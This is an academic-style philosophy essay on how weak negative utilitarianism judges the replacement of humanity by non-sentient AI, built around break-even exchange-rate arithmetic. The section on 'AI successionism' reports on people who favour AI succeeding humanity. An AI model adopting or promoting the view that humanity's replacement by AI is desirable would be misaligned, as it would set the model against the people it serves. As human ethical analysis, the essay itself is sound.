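# Weak negative utilitarianism and the replacement of humanity by non-sentient AI

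## Non-sentient successors and the views that give suffering extra weight

Negative utilitarianism is a family of ethical views on which suffering matters more than happiness. On the strictest version, only suffering matters. On the mildest, called weak negative or negative-leaning utilitarianism, happiness also matters but suffering counts more, and enough happiness can still outweigh any suffering. Classical utilitarianism weighs the two equally, so the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering.

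These views differ on whether it would be bad if AI systems replaced humanity, a question that writers on artificial intelligence now take seriously. The answer depends largely on what the successors experience. If they feel joy, their joy counts toward the total. Non-sentient successors are AI systems that replace humanity and have no experiences, so nothing feels good or bad to them. They might run factories, prove theorems and travel to other stars without enjoying or minding any of it. Whether real AI systems have experiences is a separate question, since non-sentient successors lack them by definition.

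### Sentience, welfare and a world worth zero

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which is different from intelligence. Shiller's 2017 *Bioethics* article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, lists traits that might matter morally in an artificial mind, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness and unhappiness, creativity, cognitive flexibility and philosophical insight. A machine could perhaps be creative and flexible in its thinking but unable to feel happy or unhappy.

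Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. Some philosophers count only pleasant and unpleasant experience, while others add friendship, achievement or the satisfaction of desires. A machine with goals might have a kind of welfare on theories that count satisfied desires even when nobody feels the satisfaction. The argument about non-sentient successors does not cover such theories and concerns only happiness and suffering.

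Suppose a future contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, and one unit of suffering counts as much as w units of happiness. The value of that future is then H − wS. A world of non-sentient machines contains no happiness or suffering, so its value is zero for any w. People who disagree sharply about the weight of suffering can therefore agree on the value of such a world.

However, a move to a world worth zero is a loss if the human future would have been good on balance, and a gain if it would have been bad. Similarly, a person whose bank balance changes to zero is poorer if she had savings and richer if she was overdrawn.

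Not everyone who gives priority to suffering accepts this scale. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding picture empty space as flawless and peaceful. They deny that adding anything could improve it, because they find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. The philosopher David Benatar goes further. Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that, for Benatar, the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to benefit from it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad. On this view, a world without people is positively good. A weak negative utilitarian accepts neither position, because she holds that happiness has positive value and that its absence leaves the world with less value than it could have had.

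The discussion so far concerns axiology, the study of which outcomes are better than others. Which acts are right is a separate question. Negative utilitarians are consequentialists, so they hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Other views don't have to accept this link. Knutsson and Vinding point out that someone could believe there are no positive goods and still hold that destroying anything is wrong. So even if a world of non-sentient machines were better than the human future, concluding that anyone may bring it about would require a further premise about right action.

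### From absolute to weak

The idea of an asymmetry between suffering and happiness comes mainly from Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. In 1958 R. N. Smart named the principle and raised its most famous objection, that someone who wanted only to minimise suffering would support destroying the world, because this would cause far less suffering than ordinary life does. Popper answered that he had meant it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, not as a criterion of right action. Replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing is in effect a new version of Smart's case, except that the world is still populated afterwards.

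Smart's objection is stronger against some negative utilitarians than others. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a 2013 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows why by distinguishing four kinds of the view. Ord rejects all four, and he wrote the essay to talk friends in the effective altruism community out of negative utilitarianism.

Absolute negative utilitarians count only suffering. Ord asks the reader to imagine a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people will be left with the mild pleasures of muzak (piped background music) and potatoes, an image he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An absolute negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to, because neither world contains any suffering and the two are therefore equally good. She also would not object if the people lost even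 these pleasures and ceased to exist, provided this caused no suffering.

This indifference disappears if happiness has any weight at all. Even if happiness only breaks ties, the utopia is better than the world of muzak and potatoes, and a world where nobody feels anything is worse than both. Lexical negative utilitarians let happiness do no more than break ties, since they hold that no amount of it can outweigh any amount of suffering, however small. Ord objects with an example from the same utopia, in which someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn but the pleasure of smelling the rose already makes up for the pain. To prevent that prick, a lexical negative utilitarian would have to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes. Thomas Hurka, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, gives a case still closer to replacement, where the choice is between billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has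 a brief toothache, and nothing at all. A strong negative utilitarian must choose the second, which Hurka calls "absurd".

A lexical-threshold view avoids these cases by holding that happiness can outweigh thorn pricks and toothaches, but that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Ord cites David Pearce, who writes that no amount of happiness or fun can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. On this view, one such horror makes a world worse than an empty one.

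On the weak negative view, enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, but it takes more happiness than on the classical view. Take a life with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. A classical utilitarian puts its value at 60 − 40 = 20. If each unit of suffering counts double, the value is 60 − 80 = −20, and the same life makes the world worse. Another 21 units of happiness would make its value positive. Ord allows that the trade-off may follow a nonlinear function instead of a fixed rate, and he doubts that happiness and suffering share a scale on which one could count for more than the other.

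Suppose non-sentient successors could painlessly replace the inhabitants of Ord's utopia. The four kinds of negative utilitarian and the classical utilitarian would then judge the replacement as follows.

| View | Utopia with no suffering | Utopia with one thorn prick | Utopia with one person in unbearable agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Equally good | Successors better | Successors better |
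| Lexical | Utopia better | Successors better | Successors better |
| Lexical-threshold | Utopia better | Utopia better | Successors better, if the agony passes the threshold |
| Weak negative | Utopia better | Utopia better | Utopia better, if its happiness exceeds the weighted suffering |
| Classical | Utopia better | Utopia better | Utopia better, if its happiness exceeds the suffering |

Weak negative utilitarians are much closer to classical utilitarians than to others who give suffering extra weight. Both add up happiness and suffering, and both would give up a happy world only if it contained enough suffering.

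Ord also describes the "practically negative" utilitarian, who is easy to mistake for a negative utilitarian but weighs happiness and suffering equally, as a classical utilitarian does. Her focus on suffering comes from a belief about the facts. In the mild form, she believes only that relieving suffering is often a more effective way to do good than promoting happiness, which Ord finds perfectly reasonable. In the strong form, she believes that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. Someone with the strong belief will consider a painless replacement an improvement even though she gives suffering no extra weight. She accepts the arithmetic in the example above but thinks 60 and 40 are the wrong numbers for most people. Ord disagrees because he thinks the average life has a non-negligible amount of positive wellbeing.

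How much weight suffering should get and how much suffering there is are separate disagreements. Torres gives suffering extra weight and leans towards believing that the world is in fact very bad. Torres nevertheless does not favour human extinction, for reasons based on a different way of judging extinction.

### The debate about replacement

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The dispute is about the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, which Torres accepts with some qualifications, that state adds nothing to the harm of the process. On further-loss views, humanity's absence is bad in itself or because of what would be lost with it, such as future happiness, art or science. Pro-extinctionists hold that being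 extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn any violent means of bringing it about.

Whether weak negative utilitarianism counts being extinct as bad depends on how much happiness and suffering the human future would contain. If the happiness would outweigh the suffering, even after suffering is given extra weight, losing that future is a further loss beyond any harm involved in going extinct. If the weighted suffering would be greater, a weak negative utilitarian has to agree with pro-extinctionists that being extinct is better, whatever she thinks of the process of going extinct.

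Whether replacement by AI counts as human extinction depends on how "humanity" is defined. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, an AI system that killed everyone would itself count as humanity, so humanity would not have gone extinct. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also include non-biological descendants, but only those whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. If moral status requires sentience, their definition excludes the non-sentient successors that Bostrom's includes.

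The best-developed philosophical case for replacement is Shiller's. He argues that when people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively little sacrifice to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Human lives fall well short of the best possible, because people age, fall ill, want what they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Designers could leave such defects out of artificial creatures, which might also need fewer resources. Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should let them replace it. He does not propose to force this on anyone, and imagines the human population dwindling over generations, with the last humans having their artificial progeny for company.

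Shiller's argument depends on the wellbeing of future generations to justify the sacrifice, and successors without consciousness would have no wellbeing. He calls the assumption that people could create conscious minds artificially "integral" to his case, and he concedes that a sceptic may reasonably deny that anyone could know when they had succeeded.

Many other theories of welfare also lead to Shiller's conclusion, given his assumption. Replacing one happy person with ten much happier machines raises total welfare, average welfare and the prioritarian sum, in which benefits to the worse off count extra. Group prioritarianism is meant to avoid this result. It applies the extra weight to whole groups, so the better off the machines are as a group, the less good one more happy machine does. If the weight falls steeply enough, an additional machine eventually does less good than the human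 it would displace. Non-sentient successors don't raise this problem, because they have no welfare to weigh against the human's.

In 2026 the press covered the subject as "AI successionism". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described a symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", held in New York the previous September and attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch currently carrying it, and asked whether AI should take over if it could carry the flame further and generate kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine. His interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning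 (the training of AI systems by reward), holds that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Sutton also refers to consciousness, saying that our understanding, our intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will" can go on "without meat humans".

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label "AI successionism" covers only people who want newly built machines to displace humanity, and hides a larger group who want to become the successors themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Non-sentient successors belong with the newly built machines, since those who want to be uploaded do not hope to become something that feels nothing. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a related worry among people in San Francisco that humans will live on under the rule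 of a benevolent AI. In that future, human happiness and suffering would both continue rather than be replaced.

Some successionists give reasons for replacement that don't depend on whether the successors have experiences. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, speaks of faith in the universe's drive toward increasingly intelligent systems. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he could accept the end of humans because AI systems had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as a call for replacement, though IBTimes UK's *Elon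 Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also mentions his continuing concerns about AI safety. All three remarks place value in intelligence or in a cultural inheritance, either of which could survive in machines that feel nothing.

No utilitarian can use that defense, because intelligence and inheritance have value for her only if they make somebody better off. Her only reason to favor non-sentient successors is that human suffering would stop. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical account of how such ideas spread, suggests that dwelling on the negative aspects of the human condition makes replacement seem less tragic. That may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it does not settle whether the idea is correct. For a weak negative utilitarian, the end of human suffering would have to outweigh both the lost happiness and any suffering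 the transition caused. Whether it does depends on whether her exchange rate is above the break-even rate.

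## The argument and the exchange rate at which it fails

According to an argument with four premises, a weak negative utilitarian should regard replacement by non-sentient successors as a loss:

1. Happiness has some positive weight, although suffering has more.
2. Human lives are net positive.
3. Non-sentient successors feel nothing, so they add neither happiness nor suffering.
4. The transition from humanity to its successors would cause suffering of its own.

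The supposed conclusion is that replacement would make things worse, because happiness would disappear, nothing would make up for it, and people would suffer along the way.

The conclusion does not follow unless we specify how much more weight suffering gets than happiness, and none of the premises does this. The premises themselves seem modest. Weak negative utilitarians accept premise 1 by definition, and premise 3 is true by stipulation. Premise 4 is hard to deny for any transition that people would notice, though it doesn't settle how much suffering there would be. Premise 2 looks like the only real claim about the world, and most people believe it.

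### What the premises leave open

Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, a study of the ethics of energy policy, state premise 1 precisely. They multiply suffering by a number α and happiness by a smaller positive number β, then add the results. Only the ratio of α to β affects which outcome is better, so one can divide by β and use the exchange rate w = α/β.

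Since α is larger than β, w must be greater than 1. Nothing limits how large it can be. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, then w is 2. If α is 1 and β is 0.001, then w is 1,000, and happiness still has some positive weight. Knutsson (2016) accordingly describes weak negative utilitarianism as a wide range of views, from caring almost only about reducing suffering to caring almost as much about happiness. (Whether happiness and suffering share a scale on which such ratios make sense is a separate dispute.)

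Premise 3 rules out the usual utilitarian case for replacement, because non-sentient successors would have no happiness to make up for the loss of humanity's. In a paper defending negative utilitarianism, Knutsson (2019) describes a scenario in which someone kills everyone on Earth and replaces them with new beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose total wellbeing is slightly greater. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right. He also quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who looks forward to a peaceful succession and imagines a starry sky in which each light is "a blissful robot".

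### The break-even rate

Let H and S be the happiness and suffering that continued human life would contain, and T the extra suffering that the transition would cause. Anything that would happen in both futures cancels out, including the ordinary joys and pains of the last generation if it lives as it would have anyway.

If humanity continues, the future is worth H − wS. If non-sentient successors take over, the happiness and the suffering both disappear and only the suffering of the transition remains, so the future is worth −wT. Replacement is better when

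−wT > H − wS.

Adding wS to both sides gives

w(S − T) > H.

S − T is the net amount of suffering that replacement prevents. If it is positive, one can divide by it, and replacement is better whenever w is greater than

w* = H / (S − T).

This is the break-even rate. If T is at least as large as S, then w(S − T) is zero or negative and cannot exceed H, so replacement is worse at every exchange rate.

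Suppose H is 100, S is 20 and T is 2. The human future then contains five times as much happiness as suffering, and the transition causes a tenth of the suffering it prevents. The break-even rate is 100/18, or about 5.6.

| Exchange rate (w) | Value if humanity continues | Value if successors take over | Result of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (classical) | 80 | −2 | Worse by 82 |
| 3 | 40 | −6 | Worse by 46 |
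| 5 | 0 | −10 | Worse by 10 |
| 10 | −100 | −20 | Better by 80 |

At w = 3 the argument reaches the right conclusion. At w = 10 all four premises are still true, at least if "net positive" means that there is more happiness than suffering, but replacement is now an improvement. Someone with this exchange rate still counts all 100 units of happiness as a real loss, and she would change her mind if the human future contained another 81. But replacement also prevents 18 units of suffering on balance, which count as much to her as 180 units of happiness.

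The table also shows that the suffering of the transition supports the conclusion less than one might expect. A higher exchange rate w strengthens the objection to a painful transition, since the same 2 units of suffering count as 6 at w = 3 and 20 at w = 10. But it gives the same extra weight to the 20 units of suffering that would otherwise have occurred, so each increase of 1 in w moves the comparison 18 units in favour of replacement. A higher w favours continuation only if the transition causes more suffering than it prevents.

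T raises the break-even rate. If the transition were painless, the rate would be 100/20 = 5. With 2 units of transition suffering it is about 5.6, with 10 units it is 10, and with 18 units it is 50. The increase is small when T is much smaller than S and grows rapidly as T approaches S.

If w is between 5 and 5.6, a weak negative utilitarian would regard the human future as bad but still oppose replacing humanity. At w = 5.2, for example, the human future is worth 100 − 104 = −4, so she would agree with pro-extinctionists that being extinct is better than continuing. But going extinct would itself have a value of −10.4, which outweighs the 4 she would gain by avoiding that future.

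The same arithmetic applies to small choices. Ord imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. The break-even rate is 10/5 = 2, so a weak negative utilitarian has to oppose the trade if her exchange rate is greater than 2. Ord uses the example to argue that such views go against people's own interests. It also shows that someone who gives happiness positive weight may still reject a trade that produces more happiness than suffering.

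Nobody knows H, S or T in advance. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls the survival of humanity "a kind of gamble" that could go well or very badly. If one values gambles by their average result, the formula still works, provided one averages the quantities before dividing. For example, if the transition is painless, there might be two equally likely futures, one with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, the other with 20 of happiness and 40 of suffering. Their break-even rates are 10 and 0.5, which average 5.25. But the expected happiness is 60 and the expected suffering is 25, so the correct rate is 60/25 = 2.4. Someone with an exchange rate of 4 who used 5.25 would oppose replacement when her own view favours it. Averaging the rates gives the two futures equal weight, although the second contains most of the suffering.

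Mogensen does not assume that averaging is the right way to value gambles. Someone especially anxious to avoid the bad future could prefer a world certain to be worth zero at an even lower exchange rate.

### Two meanings of "net positive"

The example with w = 10 is a counterexample only on one reading of premise 2. A defender of the argument can reply that at w = 10 the human future is worth −100, so it isn't net positive and the premise is false. Whether this reply works depends on who is weighing the suffering against the happiness.

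On the weighted reading, "net positive" means positive according to the weak negative view itself, that is, H − wS is greater than zero. The argument is then valid, because if the human future is worth more than zero and a future with non-sentient successors is worth zero or less, replacement must be a loss. But this is hardly an argument, because premise 2 now means that the human future is better than nothing even after suffering gets its extra weight. Premise 1 adds nothing, since a future could not have positive value if happiness had no weight. Premise 4 is also unnecessary, because even a painless transition would be a loss. A weak negative utilitarian who favours replacement will reject premise 2, and nothing else in the argument gives her a reason to accept it.

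On the unweighted reading, "net positive" means that there is more happiness than suffering (H > S). This is the more natural meaning, and people with different moral views could investigate the claim together. But the argument is invalid on this reading. In the example, H is 100 and S is 20, happiness has positive weight, the successors feel nothing, and the transition causes suffering, yet replacement is better at w = 10.

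If H is greater than S, it follows only that the break-even rate is above 1. That is enough for a classical utilitarian, whose exchange rate is exactly 1, but not for a negative utilitarian, whose rate is by definition above 1. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that w is no greater than H/(S − T).

A life can be "net positive" in wellbeing or in moral value, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A weak negative utilitarian can consistently believe that a life is good for the person living it and that the world would have been better without it. So evidence that most people are happier than they are unhappy doesn't show that the human future has positive value on every view that counts happiness. Ord is careful to distinguish the two meanings. He writes that the average life has positive wellbeing, and adds in parentheses that it also has net positive moral value, "if you think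 those things are different". A classical utilitarian has no reason to think they are.

Arrhenius and Bykvist make the same point about their own theory, which gives negative moments more weight than positive ones. They note that a life whose total utility is above zero need not have a positive value. The extra weight for suffering can make its value negative, while a life with more suffering than happiness always has a negative value.

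The word "lives" in premise 2 is also a little misleading, because the test concerns totals, and the total could be bad even if almost every life were good. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay on how people who prioritize preventing bad outcomes should try to influence the future, describes a "flawed paradise" in which, say, 99% of lives are happy and 1% are in constant misery. Suppose that each happy life contains 10 units of happiness and each miserable life contains 100 units of suffering. Every hundred people then have 990 units of happiness and 100 of suffering between them, so the break-even rate is 9.9 if the transition is painless. A weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of 10 would accept the replacement of this world, although 99 out of 100 people in it never suffer.

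The unweighted claim is not trivial either. If it is false, replacement can be better without any extra weight for suffering. With H at 10, S at 20 and T at 2, the break-even rate is about 0.56, which is below the classical rate of 1. One of Knutsson's objections to classical utilitarianism is that a classical utilitarian must also approve of painlessly killing everyone if the future would contain more suffering than happiness.

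### When any positive weight is enough

Sometimes the weight given to suffering makes no difference. The clearest case is a future with no suffering to prevent, such as Ord's utopia before anyone pricks a thumb. S is zero there, so replacement can only remove happiness, which is a loss if happiness has any positive weight.

The other case is a transition that causes at least as much suffering as it prevents. If S is 20 and T is 25, replacement adds 5 units of suffering and removes all the happiness. A weak negative utilitarian will oppose it at any exchange rate, and so will an absolute negative utilitarian, who gives happiness no weight. If S and T are equal, the absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent, but someone who uses happiness only to break ties will favour continuation.

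R. N. Smart's world-destruction objection to absolute negative utilitarianism therefore works only if T is smaller than S. As w grows, the test for the weak negative view approaches the same comparison. Someone with an exchange rate of a million still counts happiness, but in practice she is very close to an absolute negative utilitarian.

In all these cases, the amount of suffering stays the same or increases when happiness disappears, so Premise 1 alone can settle the comparison. Arrhenius and Bykvist defend a principle of this type, which they call Positive Pareto. If two worlds contain the same people and the same moments of suffering, but somebody is happier at some moment in one of them, then that world is better. A weak negative utilitarian can accept this principle, though an absolute negative utilitarian has to reject it. But it does not apply to a comparison between the human future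 and a world of non-sentient machines, because the two differ in suffering as well as happiness. Replacement usually removes some of each, so the comparison requires an exchange rate between them.

Arrhenius and Bykvist write that, for their theory, elimination is "no problem since happiness is always given some weight". They are checking only that the negative moments do not always determine by themselves whether elimination is better. Any view that gives happiness some weight can meet this condition, including one that favours elimination in most cases. They are therefore not claiming that any positive weight is enough to make eliminating humanity a loss, although the quotation sounds like that when read on its own.

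Arrhenius and Bykvist's own theory can also favour an empty world. It puts an upper limit on the value of a happy moment, each further happy moment in a life adds less than the one before, and each further happy life adds less to the value of the world. Suffering has no such limit. Suppose the best possible life is worth 100 and each additional happy life counts for nine-tenths as much as the previous one. The total value of any number of happy lives then can't exceed 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000. If the miserable lives in the same world add up to −1,000 or worse, no amount of happiness can compensate for them. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this "radical suffering" and accept that a world containing it is bad. An empty world would then be better, even though every happy moment in the populated one had some positive value.

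They classify the theory as weak because it gives happiness some weight. It doesn't meet the definition of a weak negative view used here, which requires that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. The difference matters when the amounts of happiness and suffering are large. With a fixed exchange rate, doubling both H and S leaves their ratio unchanged, so a larger population with the same mixture of happiness and suffering is no closer to the point where replacement becomes better. If the value of happiness has a ceiling, doubling both can turn a good future into a bad one.

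### Althaus's two ratios

The break-even test closely resembles one in Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, which suggests that people choosing between making human extinction less likely and making the future less bad should compare two numbers.

One is the normative ratio, or N-ratio, which measures how much more important someone thinks it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 considers it a hundred times as important. The other is the expected ratio, or E-ratio, which measures how much more good than bad someone expects the future to contain. An E-ratio of 1000:1 means that she expects a thousand times as much good. (Althaus's summary swaps the definitions, but these examples make the intended meaning clear.)

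For a utilitarian the good is happiness and the bad is suffering, so the N-ratio is w and the E-ratio is H/S. The more the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the better the future looks and the more reason there is to prevent extinction. Comparing the two ratios is the break-even test with T set to zero. In the example with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, the E-ratio is 5. Dividing the E-ratio by 1 − T/S accounts for the transition. Here T/S is 0.1, and 5/0.9 gives the same break-even rate of about 5.6.

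Althaus's figures show that a high exchange rate doesn't by itself make someone favour replacement. A person with an N-ratio of 100:1 gives suffering far more weight than most people would. But if her E-ratio is 1000:1, she still regards the future as very good, because a thousand units of happiness outweigh one unit of suffering that counts a hundredfold. Someone with an N-ratio of only 2:1 who expects equal amounts of happiness and suffering would regard the future as bad. Unlike the first person, she would accept a painless replacement, although her moral view is much closer to the classical one.

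However, Althaus did not design his ratios to decide whether humanity should go extinct. He concludes that when the N-ratio is higher than the E-ratio, reducing the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale becomes more attractive, as does improving the future without changing how likely that future is. A choice between continuation and replacement leaves out these options. If people could halve the suffering in the earlier example, S would fall to 10, the human future would be worth 100 − 100 = 0 at w = 10, and the case for a painful transition would disappear. So even someone whose exchange rate is above the break-even rate may have a better option than replacement.

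The exchange rate and the break-even rate have to use the same units. To estimate N-ratios, Althaus proposes asking people to imagine a utopia of X happy people that also contains 100 people in extreme suffering, and to name the smallest X for which they would create it. An answer of one million means 10,000 happy lives for each life of extreme suffering. One can't compare that figure directly with a break-even rate for hours of ordinary pleasure and pain, because a utopian life and a life of extreme suffering are much larger units, and they need not be equally large. If the units match, their size doesn't affect the verdict. Measuring suffering in units half as big doubles S and T, which halves the break-even rate, but it also halves the exchange rate, because each unit contains half as much suffering.

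A single exchange rate may also not be enough. Althaus describes a hypothetical woman, Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for a single hour of it. Her exchange rate depends on the type of suffering, so she has to weight each type separately before adding them up. Suppose 18 of the 20 units of suffering in the example are mild and count double, while the other 2 are severe and count thirtyfold. The mild suffering comes to 36 and the severe suffering to 60, so the human future is worth 100 − 96 = 4. If the 2 units of transition suffering are mild, replacement is worth −4. If they are severe, it is worth −60. For Anna, a transition that causes far less suffering than it prevents can still be a very large loss if the suffering it causes is severe.

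### How rarely is "rarely"?

Since the conclusion fails above the break-even rate, a more cautious version would be that weak negative views rarely favour replacement by non-sentient successors. This allows for exceptions, but it is unclear what one should count to decide whether they are rare.

Counting possible exchange rates doesn't settle how often weak negative views favour replacement, because the result depends on how their weights are written. In the example, replacement is worse at every rate from 1 to about 5.6 and better at every higher rate. The range above 5.6 has no end, so on this way of counting, weak negative views nearly always favour replacement. But the same views can also be described by how much happiness counts relative to suffering, which is 1/w and lies between 0 and 1. Replacement is better only when 1/w is below 0.18, so 82% of this range favours continuation.

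Knutsson raises a similar difficulty about counting scenarios. Defenders of classical utilitarianism might say that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer possible situations, or in a smaller share of them, than negative utilitarianism does. He replies that this is too unclear unless they specify how to count situations. The same objection applies to the claim that weak negative views favour replacement in only a small share of possible futures, since one can always imagine more futures of either type.

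*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* points out that a view's weights alone don't determine whether it gives priority to preventing bad outcomes in practice, since that can also depend on how much good and bad people can expect to bring about or prevent. Many people who care deeply about creating happiness also agree that a future would be worse than extinction if most lives in it were hellish. They differ from people who give priority to suffering in how readily they consider a future worth having despite the suffering it contains. An exchange rate is one way to measure this difference of degree.

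The word "rarely" therefore has to refer to exchange rates that people hold or have good reason to hold, and to credible estimates of H, S and T. The claim would be that few of these exchange rates are above the break-even rates that those estimates produce. Evidence and argument could support or undermine this claim. An exchange rate of a million is possible, but it counts for little if nobody can defend it. A future consisting mostly of torture is also possible, but it should affect the estimate only in proportion to its probability.

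Ord reports that advocates of weak negative utilitarianism tend to say that the average human life has a net negative moral value. If he is right, many people who hold the view believe that their exchange rate exceeds H/S, and they should regard replacement as a gain unless the transition would cause a good deal of suffering. They might be mistaken about how much people suffer, and better evidence could then change their verdict without changing their values. But we can't infer their verdict from the average person's exchange rate and the average person's estimate of human happiness, because those who give suffering the most weight may also think there is the most of it.

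## What it means to weigh suffering more than happiness

An exchange rate means little unless someone can explain how large a unit of happiness is and what makes it the same size as a unit of suffering. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can. If they are right, the break-even rate has the same problem, since it is a ratio of happiness to suffering.

### A scale with a zero and a unit

According to Knutsson, one can say that suffering gets more weight than happiness only if both lie on a single scale. That scale needs a zero point and numbers that support ratios, so that one experience can be twice as intense as another. The measurement must also be factual, so that people with different values could agree on it. If more than one person is involved, the scale must allow comparisons between people.

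Utilitarians cannot compare the total wellbeing of populations of different sizes on a scale with an arbitrary zero, as Brown (2023) explains in *Better than nothing*, a paper on what makes a life good or bad for the person living it. He illustrates an arbitrary zero with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. The zero matters when population sizes differ because an extra life raises or lowers the total depending on which side of zero it falls. Replacement is the extreme case of a difference in population size, because it leaves no human lives.

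Suppose a woman rates three equally long periods of her life at 3, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The break-even rate for a painless transition depends on which rating counts as neutral. If 5 is neutral, she has 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, so the rate is 1.5. If 4 is neutral, she has 5 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, so the rate is 5. If 6 is neutral, she has 2 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, so the rate is 0.5.

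It makes sense to say that a weak negative utilitarian has an exchange rate above 1 only if happiness and suffering share a scale. If they had separate scales, as length and weight do, anyone could change the unit of suffering without changing the unit of happiness, and the same moral view could have a rate of 3 or of 0.3.

### The incoherence argument

Ord sees no natural unit that happiness and suffering share, and he can think of only two ways to put them on one scale. The first measures each experience by how morally good or bad it is. A unit of happiness then matters exactly as much as a unit of suffering by definition, so weak negative utilitarianism becomes classical utilitarianism. The second measures each experience by how much it adds to or takes away from the person's wellbeing. A weak negative utilitarian can then say that suffering counts for more morally than it does for the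 person. Ord considers this the only coherent version of the view, but he thinks it faces a worse objection, that it requires opposing changes that are good for everyone.

Griffin (1979), in *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?*, gives a reason to doubt that we can measure happiness and unhappiness without making value judgments. He suggests that in some situations, judging that an amount of happiness equals an amount of unhappiness is "not independent of, not distinguishable from" being indifferent to having both. For example, someone who wonders whether the joy of a holiday was as great as the pain of the broken leg that ended it may be able to answer only by asking whether she would accept the two together, and her answer would already reflect how much she minds pain.

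In a 2010 article that Knutsson quotes, Hurka raises the same difficulty for G. E. Moore and Jamie Mayerfeld, who both hold that pain is worse than pleasure is good. An objector could say that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure just means that the pain is more evil than the pleasure is good, and doesn't describe a separate psychological fact. Hurka writes that there would then be no difference between giving pain and pleasure equal weight and giving pain more weight.

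Knutsson essentially accepts the objection but denies that it counts against weak negative views in particular, since saying that a unit of happiness has the same weight as a unit of suffering also requires comparing the units without relying on their value. In its *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering likewise asks what it would mean for suffering to matter "as much" as happiness.

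A classical utilitarian can use Ord's moral scale, on which equal weighting is true by definition, but this gives her no advantage because anyone can adopt the same convention. Even someone who thinks that only a lifetime of joy could make up for a bad toothache can adopt it, by saying that the toothache contains a great many units of suffering. Equal weighting becomes a substantive moral claim only if something other than value fixes the units, and such a scale would make unequal weighting coherent too.

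### What could serve as a unit

The oldest candidate is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in how good or bad an experience feels that a person can detect. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed something like it in 1881, and Tännsjö later developed the idea. On this measure, a pleasure ten noticeable steps above neutral is the same size as a pain ten steps below. Counting steps requires no opinion about how bad pain is. Tännsjö gives each step equal weight, but a weak negative utilitarian could use the same steps and require three of pleasure to make up for one of pain. Both must assume that all noticeable steps are equally large, though someone could reasonably suspect that the last step into agony is larger than the step from comfortable to slightly more comfortable.

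The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests comparing happiness and suffering by felt intensity, an option it thinks Ord overlooked. However, it calls the assumption that the two share an intensity scale questionable. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, describes how one might measure intensity. Some psychologists believe that people can match different kinds of sensation, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste. If people can also match a pleasure to a pain, multiplying intensity by duration gives the quantity of each. One could then ask whether adding equal quantities of both to a life makes it better or worse.

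Woodard tried to compare the quantity of pleasure in thirty minutes of a warm bath with the quantity of pain in thirty minutes of being cold. He could not reach a confident answer, and he suspected that his sense of which quantities were equal came from a judgement about their value. He leaves open that other people may be better at making this comparison.

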